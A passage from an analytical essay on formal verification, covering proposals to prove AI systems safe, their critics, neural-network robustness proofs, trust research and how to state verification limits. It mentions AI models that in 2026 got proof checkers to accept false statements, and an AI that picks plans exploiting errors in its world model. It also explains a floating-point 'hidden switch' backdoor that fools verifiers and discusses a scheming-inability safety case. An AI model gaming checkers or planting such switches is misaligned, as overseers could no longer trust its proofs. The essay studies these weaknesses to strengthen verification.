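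A researcher could test this by surveying engineers about their trust in formal verification before and after a widely reported failure. The survey would need about 390 people each time to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who trust it. With 216 people, the number who responded to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, it would have a good chance of detecting only a fall of about 13 points or more. A moderate loss of trust could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, so it is reasonable to fear that failures erode trust, even though most of the evidence so far suggests they don't.

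## What is being promised about proving AI systems safe?

The largest promises anyone now makes for formal proof are about AI. Some researchers hope to use proof to control machines that are more intelligent than people, which goes far beyond anything VIPER's sellers advertised. Most of these research proposals state their conditions, so they aren't overclaims, but nobody knows whether people can meet those conditions.

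### "Provably physically impossible"

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest promise. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Their subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI".

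In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, powerful computers run only programs that carry a proof that they obey certain rules. A neural network first learns how to do a task. Other AI tools then work out what it has learned and rewrite this as ordinary code with a proof attached. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which they thought too messy to verify. People would still write the specifications with AI's help, and would have to trust only the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines.

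They illustrate this with a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design and spread a virus. Under the plan, chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Breaking these rules would be "provably physically impossible".

They argue that this is the only path using Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a hostile AGI may find it. That is a fair point about a formal description of a computer, but a system with a proven safety property can still be unsafe in practice, because an attacker can exploit something the description leaves out, as the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi did.

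Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. This is true of logic, but not of every program that checks proofs. In 2026, AI models found several ways to get Lean and Rocq to accept false statements. A 300-line checker would at least give them much less code to attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that AI would take over the work of proving programs correct has held up well. AI agents now write proofs millions of lines long about working software. The other half of the plan, turning an AI's learned knowledge into code, has made less progress, since the leading AI systems are still neural networks. They worried that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could do this itself, which some researchers would consider too late. They hoped that tools for examining networks from outside would make it possible sooner.

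### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a more careful proposal, followed eight months later. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

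The verifier can examine each output before anyone acts on it, so the AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee still depends on a model, which now has to cover whatever part of the world the AI might affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
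| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that look only at inputs and outputs | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

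They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Even at level 9, the guarantee can be a proven limit on the chance of harm, such as one in a million, rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

They also allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then

*P(the system stays within the specification) ≥ (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>*

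With an ε of one in 10,000, the system is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, but only 37% for 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second. Guaranteeing a 99% chance for a year at that rate would require an ε of about one in three billion. The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But nobody knows how to measure ε for a model of the economy or of human behaviour, so for most ambitious uses there is no value to put in the formula.

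### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple went on to direct the main attempt to build such a system, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of risky research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

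The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning shortly before applications closed because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the competition's £18 million to its software tools.

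ARIA also cancelled its next round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot, but concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

Nora Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, will instead build open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software, and will try them first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA invited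 some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, which should produce better evidence than the builders' own tests.

ARIA says its conviction remains the same, and its reasons for the change don't suggest that the mathematics failed. Still, proving that a firewall works is much closer to the seL4 team's work than to controlling a superintelligent machine.

### Does the world fit in a model?

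Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proof would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats any time soon. His first premise is that proofs are about symbols, so a strong guarantee about the world needs a model that matches the world closely. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by software bugs in the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but this didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

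He then argues that no such model exists for the threats people fear most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does to a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated than that one.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be true without being precise. A forecast that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be completely reliable without giving the exact temperature. One suggestion for viruses is to ignore most of the body and check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. The machine would not make any virus that might enter one, even though this would rule out some useful gene therapies.

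This addresses the demand for precision, and engineers rely on such safety margins all the time. But a model with margins wide enough to make it certainly true may forbid almost every order, which would make a DNA machine useless. Nobody has yet shown that a model of this kind can be both reliable and useful for DNA. A sequence can also do harm without entering cells as a virus, for example by coding for a toxin.

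Dickson's next premise is that even with a perfect model of a body, someone would have to measure the condition the body starts in. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain would need about a million times as much. Safety margins help here too, because a proof that covers every possible starting condition doesn't require anyone to measure the real one. They help less when the outcome depends heavily on details, as it often does with biology and people.

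Dickson's last main premise concerns who can check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that governments or companies that distrust one another could rely on the same proof certificate. Dickson accepts that they could check its logic, but asks how they would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and people who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-proof hardware, and Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges, so the two sides mostly agree about it.

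### Small probabilities and narrow tasks

Dickson also wrote that supporters mostly want failure rates of zero. This is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, but less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who explicitly allow proven limits on the probability of failure. Dickson makes a good point in reply, though, that even a low probability may not be safe enough when someone is trying to cause the failure. If a DNA machine had a 1% chance of producing a pathogen on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, a terrorist would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts.

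Limiting the guarantees to narrow tasks is a better reply. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right password. A DNA machine can check an order against a list without simulating a human body. The guarantee wouldn't cover a pathogen that isn't on the list, but it would still be worth having. Some defenders accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because people can use language for almost anything, and recommend it for power grids and supply chains instead.

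Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can challenge them. That is a real advantage over leaving them unstated, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

Omohundro, responding to Dickson's post, agreed with most of his specific comments but drew different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI that is much better at mathematics. Dickson had already granted that AI would help to find proofs, but he doubted that it would help to build models of biology or society before the dangers arrived. So far the evidence supports Dickson, since the great advances of 2026 have been in proving things, and ARIA has turned to software, where good models already exist.

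### From a property to a busy road

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of the work on AI safety, but thinks that many papers overclaim. He distinguishes four levels, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

- **Property:** the car never injures a pedestrian.
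- **Specification:** the car always brakes if its software detects a person within a certain distance.
- **Implementation:** the code and neural networks that run in the car.
- **Reality:** a wet road at night, with a child behind a parked van.

A proof usually shows that the implementation meets the specification. The specification may fail to ensure the desired property, for example because a car's software doesn't detect a child. Reality may also differ from what the engineers wrote down, as when worn brakes take longer to stop the car. Hatfield-Dodds considers each of these gaps a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

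He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He scathingly compares proving DNA safe for humans to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. This is a serious problem for proving things about the model itself, but it matters less for Dalrymple and colleagues, whose verifier can check the model's outputs instead. He also doubts that verified code written to replace neural networks could compete at the tasks machine learning does best.

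### What a proof about a neural network covers

Researchers can already prove some things about much smaller networks. The property they study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. If x is the original input and ε is the largest change allowed, the network is robust at x if

*for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)*

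The bars stand for distance, which here means the largest change to any one number in the input. For a photograph, ε might allow every pixel to become slightly lighter or darker.

Consider a toy network that receives two numbers, a and b, and computes

*score = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b) − 1*

It answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.5 + 1.1 − 1 = 0.6, so the answer is "stop sign". If each number can change by up to 0.1, then a is at least 0.7 and b is between 0.2 and 0.4, so a − b is at least 0.3 and a + b is at least 0.9. The score is therefore at least 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which proves that the answer stays the same for every input in that range.

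If each number can change by up to 0.2, the same method guarantees only that the score is at least 0.1 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.2, which isn't enough to show whether the network is robust. The network is still robust, because a − b is always positive here, so the score is 2a − 1, which is at least 0.2. The method gives a lower bound because it uses the highest value of b in one part of the formula and the lowest in the other. A method like this is sound, because it never approves a network that isn't robust, but it is incomplete, because it fails to approve some that are. Complete methods exist, but they can take impractically long on large networks.

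Local robustness is much weaker than safety. The proof covers one input and its close neighbours, so it doesn't apply to the next photograph the car takes. A sticker on the sign may change a few pixels by much more than ε. The original answer could also be wrong, in which case the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong answer for every nearby input. A network that labels every picture a stop sign is robust at every input, for every ε.

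### When 1 becomes 0

Even these modest proofs can fail on a real computer, because they assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that many verifiers handled rounding carelessly. They could efficiently search for counterexamples in networks that had been verified as robust. They also built networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

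More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these verifiers still prove things about a network that computes with exact numbers. The network people use is a different mathematical object, because its results depend on the computer that runs it.

In their simple example, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer using single precision, a common format with limited accuracy, can't store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, so it rounds that number to 2<sup>24</sup> and gets 0. Double precision gives 1 for this sum but fails in the same way for 2<sup>53</sup>. The order also matters, because 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1 even in double precision. Computers that split a sum among many processors may add the numbers in a different order each time.

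An attacker can turn this into a hidden switch. In a simplified version, let t = 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> and change the toy network so that it computes

*new score = score × (2t − 1)*

In exact arithmetic, t is 1, so the score is unchanged and every proof about the original network still holds. In single precision, t is 0, so the score is multiplied by −1 and the network no longer recognises stop signs. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that respond to the precision or order of the calculations, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested.

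Verifying a network in exact arithmetic doesn't help unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic, which is very slow. Szász and colleagues think fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, is a promising alternative. An attacker has to tamper with the network and know a good deal about the computers it will run on, so the attack mainly threatens people who accept networks from strangers.

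Ordinary engineering can invalidate the proofs even without an attacker. Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it fits into a small device. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) reports that this can change the answer for inputs near the boundary between two labels, which voids the guarantee. If a proof shows that a score is at least 0.01, but the coarser numbers can shift it by 0.02, the proof no longer rules out a wrong label. The same paper describes the known remedies for rounding as far too inefficient for practical use. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses it for proofs based on a limit to how quickly a network's output can change.

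### Amazon's 99%

Companies already sell proof as a remedy for AI's mistakes. In August 2025 Amazon's cloud business released Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's rules. It advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". An airline could use the tool to check what its chatbot tells passengers about refunds.

According to Amazon's documentation, the tool works in two stages. Language models translate the rules and the chatbot's answer into logical formulas, and a solver then determines whether the answer agrees with the rules. Only the second stage is proof. If the translation turns "30 days" into "30 working days", the solver will correctly verify the wrong statement. The 99% figure suggests that the tool includes something other than proof, since a sound solver wouldn't be wrong 1% of the time.

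The documentation made more modest claims than the advertisement. It warned that the tool ignores statements the rules don't cover and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate an AI model. The advertised "up to 99%" is also the best case, so a customer with badly written rules may get much less.

Even a true 99% accuracy rate can mislead. Suppose the tool correctly judges 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong answers, and a chatbot gets 100 of its 10,000 answers wrong. The tool would catch 99 of the 100 mistakes, which is very useful. But it would also reject 99 correct answers, so half of its warnings would be false alarms.

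### Why assumptions are the biggest problem

For AI that acts in the world, false assumptions seem to be the widest of the five kinds of gap. Specifications come close, because nobody can define "harm" in a way that covers every case. But people can often replace a vague property with a cruder one. "Nobody dies within a year as a result of this action" is fairly clear, though it leaves out many kinds of harm. Proving it would require a model that correctly predicts the action's effects on everyone it might reach, and nobody has one.

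A capable AI also makes errors in the model more dangerous because it searches for good plans. Suppose a world model wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. An AI that picks a plan at random will rarely pick one of these, but if it searches a million plans for the one that best achieves its goal, about 100 of them will be wrongly approved. Some of these may score best because they do something the model wrongly allows, and the AI will then choose one of them. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. The rating agencies' models failed in a similar way when bankers searched for the riskiest pools of loans that would still get an AAA rating.

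Faulty proofs and checkers are a smaller problem, since developers can repair a checker once someone finds the bug. Unproved parts matter a lot in practice, but engineers know how to reduce them, and AI is making that easier. A verified firewall also avoids most problems with assumptions, because it only has to pass or block data, which its designers can describe without a theory of human behaviour.

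## How should the limits of a guarantee be stated?

Anyone who relies on a proof, whether about a firewall or a neural network, needs to know what it assumes. Much of the recent advice on how to state those assumptions comes from people who had just exposed a misleading claim or had to answer for one. They agree that developers should be precise about limits, but disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about whether to focus on the proof files, the documentation, or the short claim that most people read.

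### Claims that outsiders can check

Gunton, who audited SP1 Hypercube for the Ethereum Foundation, first recommends that the proof files prove a small number of overarching theorems. SP1's developers had written dozens of separate theorems about single instructions, which readers had to combine for themselves. One theorem covering all 62 instructions would have exposed most of the problems. The developers couldn't have finished proving it without the three missing theorems, and Lean would have listed the unfinished proofs among the theorem's dependencies. They also couldn't have used the vacuous theorem about SLTI to prove it, because that theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

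Gunton also wants developers to record exact versions. SP1's proof files listed the versions of Lean and its mathematics library, but not the version of SP1 that the equations came from or the revision of the RISC-V model, so readers couldn't tell whether the proofs applied to the version they were running. Developers should publish a setup that lets anyone rebuild the proofs, and rebuild them after every relevant change to the code. Before making a public claim, they should test it in the ordinary way and have it reviewed by an AI and by people who haven't worked on the project.

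Kobeissi proposes similar practices, based on what Amazon did better than Cryspen. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief scientist, agrees with much of this. He calls proofs "living artifacts" and writes that every addition to the company's code must document its verification status. But for some modules, Cryspen didn't follow its own rule about re-verifying code. Gunton's advice is stronger here because outsiders who can rebuild the proofs don't have to trust that the company follows such rules.

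Bhargavan also warns against oversimplifying to reach a larger audience. He says his team explains in talks and to customers what it verifies, against which specification, and what it has to trust. He asks people to contact the developers before using a young library. This is reasonable for a small company, but most people who see a tagline will never get in touch. It makes sense for developers to write a short, accurate claim themselves, since someone will write a short claim about any successful product.

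### Assumptions that give users something to do

The developers of seL4 say that "Assumptions are not limitations or problems." They argue that a complete list of assumptions lets a sceptic examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is a benefit, but an assumption becomes a problem for anyone whose computer violates it.

The most useful entries on seL4's list explain what users must do. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to a computer's memory, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The developers tell users that they must verify the drivers for such devices if they want the proof to still hold. Other entries are frank about the proof's limits. The proof about leaks assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the developers add, "We know this not to be the case." In one part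 of the proof, about how the kernel reaches its own memory, people had to work out the necessary conditions by hand, and the developers write that "you have to trust us" to have found them all.

The list also has to match the user's machine. According to an older caveats file that came with seL4's code, only the version for one ARM platform had the full set of proofs. Someone running seL4 on a different processor could have read about proofs that didn't cover their version.

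Some advocates of formal methods for AI security describe proof as one layer of protection among several. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post by one of them, compares it to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every safeguard has holes, and an attack succeeds only if it gets through every slice. Proof rules out mismatches between the code and its specification, but not mismatches between the specification and the world, or side channels such as timing. The post adds that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite view.

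Describing a guarantee as "one layer among several" is a good answer to people who think verification makes other checks unnecessary. On its own, though, the phrase is too vague to help a customer, who needs to know what that particular guarantee doesn't cover.

### What a caveat costs

Companies may worry that admitting limits will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

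The table gives the combined effects from all four experiments. Each figure is the difference from readers who saw no caveat, in standard deviations.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, −0.55 means that a random reader of the vague statement would trust the number less than a random reader of the plain statement about 65% of the time. For the statement with a range, the figure is 54%, where 50% would mean no effect.

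The wording mattered more than the amount of uncertainty. Halving or doubling the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a warning. The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline figure of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

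Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source, and by just 0.12. Neither ever increased trust, so a company shouldn't expect candour to raise trust straight away.

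Later reviews mostly agree that communicating uncertainty has only small effects on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Twenty-three of the studies had found none individually, although most used fictitious communicators. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it slightly.

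If these results carry over to software, "we proved 51 of 62 instructions" should harm trust less than "some limitations apply". But Kerr and colleagues tested only uncertainty about a number, which they distinguish from uncertainty about the evidence behind it. People usually express the second kind as a list of caveats, and a list of a proof's assumptions is closer to that kind.

### When the claim turns out to be wrong

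The case for admitting limits is stronger when a claim later turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Both groups trusted the speaker equally until they read that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer 40%. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version, and ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower than in the other group.

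The new figure was outside the range of 50% to 70%, so the cautious announcement was also wrong, but it still protected the speaker. The two announcements differed in several ways, including words such as "hopefully", so the experiment can't show whether the range or the general tone was responsible for this protection.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues got a similar result in *When evidence changes*, which tested 800 people on a case where a health authority had to withdraw a statement about a vaccine's side effects. Explaining why the evidence was uncertain did no apparent harm. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports the same pattern for people who took advice from a computer agent. Stating the agent's uncertainty made no difference to trust at first, but trust fell less after an error when the uncertainty had been stated.

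The effect of stating limits may also depend on the audience. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected caveats to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. If that applies to proofs, a list of limits could reduce trust most among people who are enthusiastic about verification. However, when Van der Bles and colleagues tested migration figures, they found no such difference between people with positive and negative views of immigration.

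### Losing to a bolder rival

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) suggests an honest description of Cryspen's library, which would say that Cryspen had verified portions of its code against certain properties, and that security also depends on the compiler, processor, operating system and many other components. It concedes that such a description "does not sell" and "does not win grants."

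It gives no evidence for this, but the worry is plausible. The participants in the experiments on uncertainty judged one announcement at a time. A customer choosing between two libraries is more like the readers who compared two witnesses to a car accident and believed the confident one until they learned of a mistake. A company could therefore lose business by being the only one to admit its limits, even if the admission would do little harm when judged alone.

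Symbolic Software's wording would also reduce trust more than necessary. "Portions" and "certain properties" are the kind of vague caveat that reduced trust the most in the experiments, and they give a buyer very little information. Every rival library also depends on compilers and processors, including those with no proofs. Listing this dependence only for the verified library makes that library sound riskier than its competitors when it may well be safer.

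A fairer statement would separate the risks that all such products share from those specific to this one, and then describe its advantage. seL4's developers claim the "world's highest level of assurance" for an operating system kernel, citing proofs that extend to the binary code. People can dispute that claim, but it remains clear even though the developers publish their assumptions on the same website.

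Stated limits may still go unread, so the largest one belongs in the headline claim, and the rest can go in a document for people who want to check. Big customers and regulators could also require every supplier to fill in the same form, so that none gains by leaving limits out. Some industries have required roughly this kind of document for decades, with mixed results.

### The Nimrod's safety case

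A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Developers are supposed to start the safety case early and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. According to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, but "missed the key dangers" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). The people preparing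 it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. According to another passage, in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how this happened. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He also warned of "a false comfort in complexity" in the elaborate diagrams that engineers use to lay out such arguments.

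He still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them properly. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written with the people who operate the equipment. Following two safety researchers at York, he thought a safety case should be an argument that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". He recommended renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases, so this part of his advice remains contested. A new name would probably have done little for the Nimrod, because its assessors had reached their conclusion before they started.

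AI companies have begun to write safety cases too. Feakins and colleagues complain that most of this work is meant to justify releasing a finished system, when a safety case should shape the system's development from the beginning. They think these safety cases could become rubber stamps, though they accept that the researchers don't intend this.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They praised its clear structure, but they couldn't tell what counted as "severe harm", whether "the AI model" included its tools and memory, or how long the conclusion would remain valid. The argument was about "internal deployment",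 which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. They also credit DeepMind for publishing the argument, which made it possible for outsiders to notice the omissions.

A form for stating limits can therefore reassure people falsely. Cryspen's public status table, for example, had "yes" beside modules whose proofs the build settings skipped. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, gives a name to verification that is really performed "but covers less than it appears to cover". It would help to have a program generate as many of the entries as possible from the proof files, and to let the authors write "unknown".

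### "The entire core", rewritten

Succinct announced that it had verified "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube. Gunton's audit contains enough detail to write a more accurate claim:

*For 51 of 62 core instructions, we have proved that SP1 Hypercube accepts a single step only if it follows the RISC-V standard, under the assumptions listed below.*

| | |
|---|---|
| **Property** | If a row of SP1's table satisfies the equations and matches the machine's state before the step, the state after the step is the one RISC-V requires. We have not proved that SP1 accepts every correct step, or that a whole run is correct. |
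| **Coverage** | 40 of 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 7 of 10 control-flow instructions and 4 of 11 memory instructions. Our theorem about JALR excludes some valid jumps. We have no valid proof for SLTI, LUI, AUIPC or the seven load instructions. |
| **Assumptions** | SP1's memory protection feature is off. Stores of more than one byte use properly aligned addresses. The links between tables, the lookup tables and the handling of memory all work. Our tools translated SP1 and the RISC-V standard into Lean correctly. The proof files list the remaining assumptions. |
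| **Version** | Proof files: commit e4fa1b7, October 2025. SP1: unknown. RISC-V model: unknown. |
| **Checker** | The kernel of Lean 4, in the version given in the project's README file. |

The headline is about as long as the original and still describes an impressive result. Customers would have learned things from the table that they couldn't have guessed from the announcement. For instance, the theorems don't cover SP1 with memory protection turned on, because SP1's equations then no longer force it to check each instruction against the loaded program.

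The two unknowns are the most awkward entries. Succinct could presumably have filled them in at the time, and having to complete the form would have prompted someone to do it. Anyone issuing a statement today should also say whether the proofs have been rechecked with a Lean version released after the kernel repairs of summer 2026.

### A certificate for a camera

A hypothetical company sells cameras that read road signs, with a certificate that says "mathematically certified robust against adversarial attack". The company bases this claim on tests on 10,000 photographs, which gave these results.

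| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with a proof that small changes can't alter it | 6,120 |
| Right answer, but an attack program found a small change that alters it | 900 |
| Right answer, with neither a proof nor a successful attack | 1,580 |
| Wrong answer from the start | 1,400 |

The same five elements fit into a paragraph:

> For 6,120 of 10,000 test photographs, we have proved that our network gives the right answer even if every pixel becomes lighter or darker by up to 2 levels out of 255. We have no such proof for the other 3,880, and we know the network fails on at least 2,300 of them, either as taken or after a small change. The proofs do not apply to any other photograph, or to stickers, rain or darkness. They allow for rounding and assume that the camera's chip does arithmetic as its manual describes. They apply to version 3.2 of the network on that chip, and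 retraining the network voids them. We used one verifier, version 1.4, and have not checked its results with another.

A buyer mostly wants to know about photographs that the camera hasn't taken yet. If those resemble the test photographs, the company could estimate that it would prove robustness for 61.2% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.2% to 62.2%. Readers in the experiments accepted numbers with ranges fairly easily, but the company should call this one an estimate because no proof supports it. The estimate would also be no use for a country whose signs look different.

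A figure of 61% looks poor next to "certified robust", even if the camera is the best on the market. The company could address this by running the same attack program on rival networks and publishing the results, including any that beat its own.

### After a failure

When a verified product fails, its users first need to know which kind of gap caused the failure, so they know what else to doubt. A bug in unproved code doesn't affect the theorems. If the specification was wrong, the proof is still valid but establishes the wrong property, so anyone who relied on the intended property has no guarantee of it. If the checker had a soundness bug, every proof it accepted is in doubt until someone rechecks it.

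The notice also has to name the product that people use. In November 2025 an engineer reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same input on different computers. The fault was in an unverified fallback routine that Bhargavan's test machines had never run. He later acknowledged the mistake as his own. Symbolic Software, a competitor of Cryspen, says that when a volunteer filed a public advisory, Cryspen's maintainer asked for it to name the internal package containing the routine. That was technically accurate, but many developers who used the encryption libraries built on that package would never have seen the warning.

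Developers should be careful about what they say remains proved. Bhargavan's statement about "verified code" left room for dispute over what the term included. Listing the theorems that still held, with the date someone last checked them, would have been safer.

For the faulty jump instruction in SP1, Gunton's team could have issued a notice like this:

> SP1 Hypercube crashed on some valid jumps that use the JALR instruction. The proofs did not cover this fault, because nobody had proved that SP1 accepts every correct step and the theorem about JALR excluded these jumps. The 51 complete proofs still hold for the version of SP1 they describe. Version 6.1.0 fixes the fault, but we have not updated the proofs to match it.

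The repaired version differs from the software the proofs describe. Without the last sentence, users who install it would probably assume that the proofs had been updated along with the code.
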